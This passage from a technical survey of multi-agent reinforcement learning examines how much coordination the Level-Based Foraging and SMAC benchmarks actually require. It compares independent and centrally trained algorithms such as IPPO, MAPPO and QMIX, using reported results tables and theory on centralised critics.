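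On the map that forces both agents to act together, they must choose the same food and load it at the same time, and a fixed rule is enough to achieve both. Limited sight makes it harder to agree on a target, since the agents may see different food or none. However, the standard set limits sight only on its smaller grids, and an agent in the middle of an 8-by-8 grid can still see 25 of the 64 squares.

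### The benchmark results

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, seven of which were the LBF maps. The algorithms were the three independent learners, VDN, QMIX, MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and MADDPG, which is an off-policy method with a centralised critic. They trained each algorithm five times on each task, using a different random seed each time. In the main results, all agents shared parameters.

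For each environment, the researchers tuned every algorithm on one task with a grid search, then used the best settings on all the other tasks. The tuning task for LBF was 15x15-3p-5f. They tested each team 41 times during training, over 100 episodes each time, and reported the score from the test with the highest average across the five seeds. The table gives these scores, where 1 means that the team collected all the food in every episode. The first three algorithms are off-policy and the other four are on-policy.

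| Map | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IA2C | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x8-2p-2f-c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10x10-3p-3f-2s | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 15x15-3p-5f | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
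| 15x15-4p-3f | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 15x15-4p-5f | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Scores are mostly higher on maps where the rules require more teamwork. All three independent learners score perfectly on 8x8-2p-2f-c, where no agent can collect food alone. The low scores come from the largest grids, where one agent may be able to collect some of the food alone.

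Central training makes much less difference than the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning. Averaged over the three 15-by-15 maps, the four on-policy methods in the table score between 0.81 and 0.94, and the three off-policy methods score between 0.16 and 0.31. Averaged over all seven maps, MAA2C beats its independent counterpart IA2C by less than 0.01 and MAPPO beats IPPO by less than 0.02, while VDN and QMIX both score slightly below IQL. The two weakest algorithms overall are COMA and MADDPG, both centrally trained. COMA does poorly even though it is on-policy, with a best score of only 0.61. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to the very high variance of the quantity it uses to judge each agent's action.

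A centralised critic could help only on the two maps with limited sight, and the benefit there is small. On the 10-by-10 map, reducing sight from the full grid to two squares lowers IPPO from 0.98 to 0.70 and MAPPO from 0.99 to 0.72. MAPPO drops about as much as IPPO even though its critic still sees the whole grid during training. The largest gain from a centralised critic on any of the seven maps is 0.07, for MAPPO on the 8-by-8 map with limited sight.

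### Why off-policy learners failed on large grids

Papoudakis and colleagues' explanation for the good results of independent learning fits the nearest-food habit. They argued that on most LBF maps an agent can do well from its own observations, since it only has to go to food and keep trying to pick it up. They added that this behaviour can be a local optimum that is hard to improve on, and that joint pickups of heavier food are hard to discover. They attributed IQL's weakness to the outdated behaviour in its replay buffer, which they said hurts most where agents depend heavily on one another.

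The first part of this explanation fits the table well, but the part about the replay buffer fits less well. If outdated partners were the main problem, IQL should struggle most on the maps where every load needs a partner, but it scores 1.00 on both. VDN and QMIX should also largely avoid the problem because they learn a value for the joint action. On a fully visible grid, an old record of what the agents did and what followed remains accurate even after the agents change. Yet on the 15-by-15 maps, VDN does no better than IQL overall, and QMIX does worse. Poor tuning is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers tuned every algorithm on 15x15-3p-5f, the map where QMIX scored 0.09.

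Nor does the rarity of rewards early in training account for the pattern. If agents stand at random places and act at random, the chance that both foragers on 8x8-2p-2f-c are next to the same food and load at the same step is

$$2 \times \frac{4}{63} \times \frac{3}{62} \times \left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{5{,}900},$$

since each piece of food has four neighbouring squares, away from the edges. On 15x15-3p-5f, some agent tries to load next to food about once in 22 steps. Even if only one such attempt in ten succeeded, rewards would be about 26 times as frequent as on the small map, where IQL is perfect. A more plausible difficulty is the number of situations to learn. Two agents and two pieces of food can be arranged on the small grid in about 8 million ways, ignoring levels. Three agents and five pieces of food on the large one can be arranged in more than 10¹⁶. An algorithm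 that trains for two million steps sees very little of that.

The design leaves this possibility open because each off-policy method had a tenth as many steps as each on-policy method. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave all their algorithms the same 10 million steps on a harder set of LBF maps. They compared only centrally trained methods, including QPLEX, a value-decomposition method related to QMIX. In the map names below, the first number is the distance an agent can see.

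| Map | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s-8x8-3p-2f | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 2s-9x9-3p-2f | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2s-12x12-2p-2f | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4s-11x11-3p-2f | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7s-20x20-5p-3f | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 8s-25x25-8p-5f | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 7s-30x30-7p-4f | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

On grids of 20 by 20 and larger, the gap remains when the methods get the same number of steps, so a shortage of steps can't fully explain it there. But on the 12-by-12 map with two agents, both value-decomposition methods beat both on-policy methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that value decomposition performs worse as the number of agents grows. Their larger grids also have more agents, so the table can't separate the effect of grid size from that of agent count. In the earlier results, IQL, VDN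 and QMIX all did better on 15x15-4p-3f than on 15x15-3p-5f, which has one fewer agent and two more pieces of food. An extra agent alone therefore doesn't seem to make them fail.

Results on the smaller maps also vary a great deal between training runs. QPLEX's 0.63 on the 8-by-8 map has a reported spread of 0.48, which is consistent with some runs solving the map and others learning nothing. QMIX falls from 0.94 to 0.00 when the map gains one row and one column. A drop that large is hard to attribute to a change in the coordination required, because the rules and the numbers of agents and food items stay the same.

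Researchers still use the original maps. *QLLM* (2025) describes three of them in writing for a language model, and the description requires two simultaneous pickups only on the 8-by-8 map. Cardei and colleagues reused the 8-by-8 cooperative map and the 10-by-10 map, each with full and limited sight, and recorded failed loads as well as scores. These newer experiments give little reason to treat a high score on the standard maps as a sign of demanding teamwork, since agents that go to the nearest food already do well on the smallest map, and the largest maps mainly separate learning algorithms by how they use data.

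### Variants that change the demand

The cooperative variant changes the rules only slightly, but Papoudakis and colleagues reported that none of the nine algorithms in the original study could learn it with three or more agents, because many agents must act together before the team earns any reward. By the calculation above, a random team of three agents on an 8-by-8 grid with two pieces of food would load successfully about once in a million steps, compared with once in 5,900 for two agents. With three agents, an off-policy learner would see roughly two successes in its whole training budget.

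Even when three agents must load the same food together, the difficulty is partly search. Once all three stand next to the food, loading is never worse than not loading, and a single controller that moved them at random would wait just as long for its first reward. *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which all three agents must load a single piece of food at the same step. It makes the search easier by adding a reward of 0.33 for first reaching the food, but it also limits each agent's sight to the adjacent squares. The food's location differs from task to task, and a team gets several episodes to adapt to each new task without further training. Methods that couldn't use experience from earlier episodes did much worse on these maps. This variant therefore requires agents to use memory and find the food,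 as well as load it together.

The cooperative flag doesn't always force cooperation in larger teams. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a map with six agents, four pieces of food and a sight range of one square, and sets each food's level to the sum of the three lowest agent levels. The paper states that no agent can collect food alone. That is true if no agent's level is above 2, because the three lowest levels add up to at least 3. But *lb-foraging* allows levels up to 3 by default. In a team with levels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, the food would be level 3, so any of the level-3 agents could collect it alone. With two or three agents, the rule always requires the whole team.

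*NestRL* (2026) makes the choice of target harder instead. Two agents start on opposite halves of an 8-by-8 grid that holds three items of different types. Both must load the same item at the same step, and the episode ends once they collect one. Agents that go to the nearest food would do worse here than on the standard map, because they start on opposite sides and are more likely to head for different items. The task is close to a pure matching problem, and two agents trained together can solve it with a convention, such as always taking the first type. An agent with an unfamiliar partner has to work out which item that partner is heading for.

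Individual rewards introduce a different problem. Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, replaced the shared reward with individual ones and argued that this turns LBF into a social dilemma, where each agent's own interest works against the group's. In the opening example, the level-2 agent earns 0.4 by loading the level-2 food alone. If the level-1 agent helps, the level-2 agent gets 0.27 and the level-1 agent gets 0.13, so the team's total is unchanged. The weaker agent has a reason to go after food that the stronger one can load alone, and the stronger one has a reason to get there first instead of helping with the heavy piece.

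The dilemma disappears on two-agent cooperative maps. Both agents take part in every load, so each always receives the same fraction of the team's reward, and their interests coincide. Yet Atrazhev saw one of the clearest changes on such a map, 8x8-2p-2f-c, where QMIX with individual rewards reached its final level in just under a million steps, compared with two million in the published curves for shared rewards. A conflict of interest can't explain that. The comparison was also loose, since Atrazhev used three seeds and kept the settings that Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned for shared rewards. After retuning for each kind of reward and running ten seeds, he found that individual rewards helped QMIX and MAPPO and hurt VDN and MAA2C. All four are centrally trained, so the effect of the reward, like the effect of grid size, can't be predicted from whether training is independent or central.

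## How much coordination do the original SMAC maps require?

In Level-Based Foraging, the levels of the food and the agents determine how many agents have to load the food together. SMAC has no comparable rule. Any unit can shoot an enemy within range, and the team earns the same reward for damage no matter which unit deals it. Whether units have to work together depends on what it takes to beat the scripted enemy, and you can't tell that from a map's name.

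### What the designers meant the maps to test

Samvelyan and colleagues designed every battle so that a team would need at least one micromanagement technique to win. On the symmetric maps, some unit types are especially effective against others, and agents have to learn these matchups and protect the teammates at risk. On the asymmetric maps, where the enemy has extra units, agents have to consider enemies' health when choosing targets. The designers expected the micro-trick maps to require more cooperation.

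Corridor is the clearest example of a map that requires coordination. On open ground, the 24 Zerglings could attack each of the six Zealots from all sides, so the Zealots should wall off the narrow passage together. The wall takes several units, so one Zealot that wanders off weakens all the others. On 3s_vs_5z, the deciding tactic is kiting. Zealots are strong against Stalkers, and Samvelyan and colleagues describe leading the Zealots around the map and killing them one after another as the only way to win. Each of the three Stalkers can do most of this by itself.

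To check that the maps demanded more than basic tactics, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a simple script to control the friendly army. Every unit attacks the closest enemy until it dies, and then the whole team turns to the next closest. The script ignores the limits on what units can see. In 1,000 battles per map, it won 90% on 2s3z, 81% on 1c3s5z, 43% on bane_vs_bane, 42% on 3s5z and 12% on 10m_vs_11m. It won none on the other nine maps.

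The designers concluded that SMAC requires more complex behaviour than simple focus fire. The scripted units always agree on a target, but on most maps that is not enough to win. Good play might also require better positions, well-timed retreats, less overkill or quick reactions to how the battle is going. Of these, only quick reactions require agents to observe the battle while they fight.

### Why a fixed sequence can be optimal

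A closed-loop policy uses observations to choose actions, while an open-loop policy receives only the time step and the agent's identity, so it can only replay a learned sequence of actions. Ellis and colleagues point out that an open-loop policy can be optimal if every episode starts in the same state and the same joint action in a given state always has the same result.

The reasoning is short. Under those conditions, the total reward $G$ of an episode depends only on the sequence of joint actions $\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1}$. A team that observes the battle, or acts partly at random, will produce various sequences with various probabilities $p$, and its expected reward is their average:

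$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1}} p(\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1})\; G(\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1}) \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1}} G(\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{H}-1})$$

A team's average return over the action sequences it might play can't exceed the return of the best possible sequence. A team whose agents each memorise their own part of that sequence therefore does as well as any team can, however little the agents see.

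In the earlier example, two friendly units face two enemies with four points of health each. Both units can memorise "attack enemy 1 for two steps, then enemy 2 for two steps" and focus their fire perfectly without looking at the enemies. If enemy 1 sometimes starts with five points, units that follow this sequence will sometimes switch to enemy 2 while enemy 1 still has one point left, so a team that watches its target's health does better.

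SMAC meets the first condition almost exactly, because each map fixes the number, type and starting position of its units. Whether it meets the second is less clear. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes SMAC, lists randomness among the benchmark's features because the enemy's behaviour "differs across individual runs".

In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) examined how much episodes differ on two SMAC maps. They recorded what the agents observed in the first five steps of 1,000 episodes in which the agents acted at random. The opening observations were nearly the same every time, and the step number was enough to tell them from later ones. The step number separated the observations less easily when the units made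 ten random moves before each episode began. But five steps cover only the opening of a battle, and small differences could grow once the armies start shooting.

### Teams that cannot see the battle

Ellis and colleagues tested whole battles directly in 2022 by training a closed-loop and an open-loop version of both MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received the usual observations plus the step number, while the open-loop agents received only the step number and their own identity. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network had access to the full state in both versions. The open-loop agents were therefore still trained using estimates of how well a battle was going, but they had to act without seeing it.

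If unpredictable events mattered much, the open-loop teams should have lost. Ellis and colleagues plotted results for MAPPO on ten maps and QMIX on five, with three training runs of 10 million steps each. They trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

| Result of open-loop play | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO does as well as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
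| MAPPO and QMIX do well, but clearly worse than with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| No good policy found | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

The map 8m_vs_9m, with eight Marines against nine, comes from an earlier version of SMAC's map list. Doing well on 27m_vs_30m is relative, because even MAPPO with full observations won fewer than 60% of its training battles there. Ellis and colleagues add that open-loop play makes no difference on the easy maps in general, including 10m_vs_11m.

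The four maps in the first row are the only ones with identical armies on both sides, and the only ones on which Samvelyan and colleagues' script won more than 40% of its battles. On these maps, basic focus fire often wins, and a team can memorize an effective version of it. The enemy has a numerical advantage on every map in the last row, which leaves less room for error. It also has one on 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, but open-loop teams did much better there than the script's record would suggest. The script never won on 27m_vs_30m or MMM2, even though it reacted to every death. Without observations, QMIX could still learn much of what the script lacked on those two maps.

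Regular wins by an open-loop team show that a winning open-loop policy exists, but losses may only mean that the algorithm failed to find one. This happened on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO learned nothing and open-loop QMIX did well. The four failures are therefore only weak evidence that a team needs observations to win on those maps. Ellis and colleagues say that open-loop play failed on only four maps, which implies that it succeeded on 3s_vs_5z, the kiting map, and on 2s_vs_1sc, but they don't show open-loop curves for either.

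### What the list of legal actions gives away

The open-loop agents had some information about the battle. Like all SMAC agents, they received an available-actions mask, a list of the actions that are legal at that step. An attack is legal only if the enemy is within shooting range, so the mask shows which enemies an agent can hit.

An agent can benefit from the mask without interpreting it. Suppose both units in the example always attack enemy 1 if the mask allows it, otherwise attack enemy 2, and otherwise move forward. As soon as enemy 1 dies, the mask removes "attack enemy 1" and both units turn to enemy 2, whether enemy 1 started with four points of health or five. This fixed ranking makes the units focus their fire and switch targets at the right moment, even though neither observes anyone's health.

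In a later experiment on their harder version of SMAC, Ellis and colleagues suggested that the mask encourages agents to put heavy weight on attacks, since an agent can never choose one that is unavailable. They still wrote that on the original maps, agents "can largely repeat a fixed action sequence with little deviation". Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that agents can follow a fixed schedule of preferences while the mask makes small corrections. Running an open-loop team without the mask would test more strictly whether battles unfold the same way each time, and that team might win less often.

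The leak matters less for teamwork because the mask covers only what the agent itself can do. It contains nothing about teammates' positions, health or next actions, although a teammate's kill does show up when the target disappears from the mask.

### Predicting the value of a battle from the clock

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues examined how much QMIX's estimates of future reward depend on what is happening in the battle. They trained three QMIX teams on each of nine maps and collected 12,288 episodes from each team. They then trained a new network to predict the joint value $Q_{tot}$ that the original team's network had assigned at each step. In the new network's input, they set some features to zero in both the agents' observations and the full state. When they hid all the features, the new network had to rely on the time step.

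They measured the typical error (the root-mean-square error) as a share of the average value on that map.

| Map | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| MMM2 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% |
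| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% |

With everything hidden, the error is at most about 12% on every map except 5m_vs_6m, where it is already 14% when the network sees everything. Missing observations therefore account for only part of the error on that map. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the observations do little to inform the values. The small errors support this, but hiding everything roughly doubles the error on several maps and quadruples it on 2c_vs_64zg. The observations therefore contain some information about how a battle is going, even if the timestep contains most of it.

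They also hid the features of allies and enemies separately. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings, hiding all enemy features raised the error from 1.8% to 7%, while hiding all ally features raised it only to 1.9%. The expected reward on this map depends on how many Zerglings are left and hardly at all on the state of the friendly army. On corridor, hiding either set of features raised the error from 3.7% to about 6%, as one might expect on a map where the friendly units have to form a wall.

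On corridor, the network in the first experiment could predict the value to within 8% from the clock alone, yet no open-loop team learned to win. One explanation for this apparent conflict is that predicting a value is easier than choosing an action. The episodes came from teams that had finished training. If such a team plays much the same way in every battle, the remaining reward decreases on a regular schedule, which a network can learn without knowing what any unit should do next.

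A unit chooses an action by comparing alternatives, and their values can differ by less than the prediction error. A Zergling has 35 points of health, so the full reward on corridor is 24 × (35 + 10) + 200 = 1,280 points. SMAC rescales this to 20, so killing one Zergling earns about 0.7. The typical error with everything hidden is 0.55, which means the prediction could be off by most of the reward for a kill. A unit deciding whether to hold its place in the wall or step forward may need a much more precise prediction.

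The low errors are therefore good evidence that trained teams meet similar situations at similar times, but an open-loop victory is stronger evidence that agents could win without observing anything.

### Acting together without reacting

A team can coordinate closely by following a memorised sequence of actions. An open-loop team on 3s5z could have all five Zealots charge at the same step and attack the same enemy while the three Stalkers shoot from behind. Each unit can use the time step to determine when to move and its agent identity to determine its role, and the team learns during training which enemy to attack first. Such a team can meet three of the five demands described earlier: acting at the same moment, settling on the same plan when several are good, and dividing roles.

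An agent that receives no observations can't use information that only a teammate has, and it can't adapt when a teammate does something unexpected. On maps where open-loop play succeeds, teams can match its win rate without either ability. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, teams with observations still win more often, but it's unclear from the experiment whether the useful observations are about teammates or only about enemies.

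Open-loop success also doesn't show whether the units could win without acting together. Researchers could test this by putting one unit out of step, for instance by playing its part of the memorised sequence several steps late, and counting how many battles the team still wins. Ellis and colleagues didn't run this test. Open-loop success also doesn't mean a map is easy to learn, because the agents still have to discover the sequence, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge can be hard when it involves focus fire.

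Even on maps where agents do need to watch the battle, an agent may have little need for what its teammates see, because most of the useful information is already in its own view. Ellis and colleagues argue that this is because SMAC units see farther than they can shoot, so a unit can walk towards any enemy it sees and attack. The two armies also start close together, so enemies are fairly easy to find.

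In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and tests programs) produced a human-readable program for each of four SMAC maps. Every unit runs its own copy, which uses only that unit's observations, available-actions mask and previous action. The programs won 100% of battles on 3s_vs_5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 99.3% on corridor and 85.3% on 8m_vs_9m. In the same study, QMIX won 6% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and none on corridor after about two million training steps.

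Those are two of the maps on which open-loop teams failed. The programs' units can win there by following rules based on their own observations, without exchanging messages. Since a program with the same local information as QMIX can win almost every time, QMIX's main obstacle was probably finding the right tactics.

Zhang and colleagues give simple rules for 3s5z_vs_3s6z. A Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units during the first few steps after the Stalker has fired. Otherwise it goes back to shooting. A friendly Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers it can see by distance, health and shield, and attacks the top-ranked one. Neither rule refers to teammates. Yet in one recorded battle, all five Zealots attacked the same enemy Stalker from step 16 to step 25 and then switched together to another. They chose the same targets because they applied the same rule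 to much the same view of the enemy.

Such a team should have trouble if its members see different enemies. The programs did have trouble when Zhang and colleagues reduced the sight range from nine to five. Without any changes to the programs, the win rate fell from 100% to 6% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 85% to 4% on 8m_vs_9m. It fell only from 100% to 93% on 3s_vs_5z, where a Stalker can kite largely by itself. The programs may also have failed because the coding agent wrote them for the longer range. When it revised them for the shorter range without playing any more battles, the win rate rose to 34% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z but fell further on 8m_vs_9m, to about 2%.

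QMIX had no such difficulty on 8m_vs_9m, winning 95% of battles with a sight range of nine and also with a range of five, which is shorter than the Marines' shooting range. A plausible reason is that its agents trained together on a map that always starts the same way, so they could settle on an order of targets in advance without needing to see the same enemies.

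## When do independent learners match centrally trained ones?

If a unit can win a battle using only its own observations, a critic with access to the whole battlefield during training should help little. SMAC scores mostly support this, but they depend heavily on how researchers set up each algorithm. Central training has a clearer advantage on some other tasks, where agents lack information that their teammates have.

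### IPPO against MAPPO and QMIX on SMAC

In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO, in which each critic sees only one agent's observations, on 16 SMAC maps. After 10 million training steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They reported 0%, 8.95% and 80% for MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic. IPPO also beat QMIX on all three maps, which are among the hardest in SMAC.

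The MAPPO figures came from an anonymous manuscript of the same period, so a different team had written and tuned that code. Schroeder de Witt's team chose IPPO's settings separately for each map, including the type of network and the number of past observations each agent received. Their agents also shared parameters. But the team also ran its own test, replacing IPPO's local critics with critics that saw the full state, and performance fell substantially on several hard maps.

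In 2021, Yu and colleagues revisited the question by tuning IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX with searches of equal size. They trained each for up to 10 million steps and measured the median win rate over six runs on each of 23 maps. The table compares their results with the 2020 figures for the three disputed maps and adds three other maps.

| Map | IPPO (2020) | MAPPO (2020) | IPPO (2021) | MAPPO (2021) | QMIX (2021) |
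|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | – | – | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | – | – | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

MAPPO's win rate on corridor went from 0% to 100% between the two studies. That gap between two implementations of one algorithm is larger than the gap between any two algorithms in the 2021 columns. With both methods tuned, IPPO came within four points of MAPPO on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO led by 24 points. IPPO matched or beat QMIX on 21 maps. Training was unreliable on some maps, which the medians don't show. Across the six runs, the standard deviation of the win rate was 33 points for IPPO on 6h_vs_8z and 34 points for MAPPO on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

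Much of MAPPO's improvement seems to come from its critic's input. SMAC supplies a global state that lists every unit's position, health, shield and weapon cooldown, but leaves out information specific to one agent, such as its identity, its available actions and its distance from other units. Yu and colleagues found that a critic given only this state did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations was ineffective, especially on maps with many agents, because the input became very large. Combining the global state with the agent's own observation worked best. Removing duplicate entries from that combination raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z from 63% to 84%, though results on that map vary a lot between runs.

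Dead units caused another problem for centralised critics. When a unit dies, its observation becomes a row of zeros plus its identity number, but the global state keeps changing. The critic must then predict rewards from unusual inputs that make up only about a fifth of its training data. Yu and colleagues got better results by replacing the critic's input with zeros and the agent's identity once that agent had died. IPPO's critic gets nearly the same input automatically. Centralised critics may therefore have done poorly in 2020 more because their input was incomplete or confusing than because they were centralised.

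### What a centralised critic can add in theory

Researchers often assumed that a critic with more information would help agents learn to cooperate. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions it makes no difference to the average update. They considered actors that see only their own histories, as in IPPO and MAPPO. Agent $i$ adjusts its policy in the direction

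$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; Q\right],$$

where $Q$ comes from either a local critic, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, or a central one, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which sees every agent's history and action. Once both critics have finished learning about the current policies, the local value is the average of the central values over everything the agent can't see:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_{-i},\, a_{-i}}\left[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\right].$$

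Here $h_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the teammates' histories and actions. The actor's part of the update, $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, is the same in all situations that look alike to the agent, so only this average affects what the agent learns.

In the climbing game, for example, suppose the column agent still chooses at random and the row agent tries row 3. A central critic correctly values that choice at 11, −30 or 0, depending on the column. The row agent's update averages these to −6.33, the same value a local critic would give. Row 1 averages 3.67 under either critic, so the row agent drifts towards row 1 even though the central critic assigns 11 to row 3 with column 1.

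Papoudakis and colleagues found the same thing in practice. Their agents played the climbing game 25 times per episode, so the best possible score was 275. IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO all scored exactly 175, or 7 per play, the same payoff at which Claus and Boutilier's learners got stuck. In a related game, agents could earn 10 by coordinating on either of two joint actions, but some mismatches brought a penalty. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine algorithms scored about 50 out of a possible 250, the return from always playing a safe pair of actions worth 2 per play.

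A central critic also makes each update noisier. In the example, the local critic gives −6.33 every time the row agent tries row 3, while the central critic's values have a standard deviation of about 17 around that average. But a local critic has to learn an average that shifts whenever teammates change their behavior, so it may be out of date. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, and acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume fully trained critics. Their proof also covers critics that score joint actions, whereas MAPPO's critic only predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, so the result applies to it only loosely.

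Giving a critic only the true state can harm learning. Suppose two foraging episodes reach the same state, with the agents and food in identical places. In the first, an agent passed the food three steps ago and remembers where it is. In the second, it took a different route and never saw the food. The agent will probably score sooner in the first episode, but a critic that receives only the current state must give both situations the same value, so it can't reward the agent for having found the food. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such critics can bias the policy update without limit. They advise against them in tasks where agents must actively gather information, and recommend critics that receive both the state and the agents' histories. Yu's best critic partly follows this recommendation, since it adds the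 agent's own observation to the state.

The 2024 paper also compared the types of critic on a wide range of popular benchmarks and found no significant performance gaps on most tasks. It attributes this to many benchmarks hiding too little information from the agents for the bias to matter. Local critics did best in environments that favour stable policies, as the variance result predicts. IPPO's parity with MAPPO on most SMAC maps therefore fits the theory fairly well, though the theory doesn't explain why IPPO succeeds at all.

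### Explanations for IPPO's success

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues credit PPO's clipping for IPPO's performance, because they think it keeps each agent's environment steadier. When they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried. Policy clipping was essential, while critic clipping helped only on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2. To check whether clipping helps merely by slowing learning, they also tried an unclipped version with a lower learning rate, but it didn't recover the lost performance.

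Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with MAPPO. A tight clipping limit of 0.05 slowed learning on some hard maps but gave consistently high final win rates, while limits of 0.2 and above often gave lower ones. Making 15 training passes over each batch of data worked badly on MMM2 and corridor, where five or ten passes worked well. Yu and colleagues suggest that large updates make the environment less stable for the other agents, but neither team measured that instability directly.

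Clipping isn't always necessary, either. In Papoudakis and colleagues' study, IA2C, which has no clipping, earned an average return of 18.6 on the corridor map, out of a maximum of about 20, while IPPO earned 18.0. On 3s_vs_5z, however, IA2C earned 4.4 and IPPO earned 19.4.

On-policy training is a second possible explanation, since an on-policy agent learns only from its teammates' current behavior. The strongest support comes from the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), where the team earns a point for each delivery. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO made between 26 and 49 deliveries per episode, while IQL, VDN and QMIX made fewer than one. But the on-policy methods trained for 40 million steps and the off-policy methods for four million. COMA, which is also on-policy, made only 1.2 deliveries.

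When methods get the same number of steps, the results are more mixed. On 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues' QMIX won only 9% of battles with the same number of steps as IPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave each method 40 million steps on harder RWARE tasks. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO made 17.1 deliveries, the off-policy method QPLEX made 11.7 and QMIX made none. In Cooperative Pong, where two agents control paddles on opposite sides of a screen and each sees only its own half, QMIX scored 199.6 and MAPPO scored 13.2. Papadopoulos and colleagues included only centrally trained methods, so their results don't show how IPPO would have done, but they do show that learning on-policy is not a general advantage.

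MAPPO and IPPO both use clipping and on-policy data. This helps explain why they often beat older methods, but not why IPPO's local critic is enough.

Parameter sharing also benefits both methods, and on SMAC it matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues retrained MAPPO with a separate network for each agent:

| Map | MAPPO, shared network | MAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100.0 | 99.1 |
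| corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |

On MMM2, using separate networks lowered performance by 78 points, whereas using IPPO instead of MAPPO lowered it by only four. The experiment doesn't show how much IPPO's performance would drop without parameter sharing, but there is no obvious reason a local critic would prevent a drop. IPPO's results on the hard maps come from agents that pool their experience, so they may not carry over to agents that learn in complete isolation.

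Agents don't need to share a network on every task. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO whose agents have separate networks, made 24.1 deliveries on the four-robot task, while MAPPO made 17.1.

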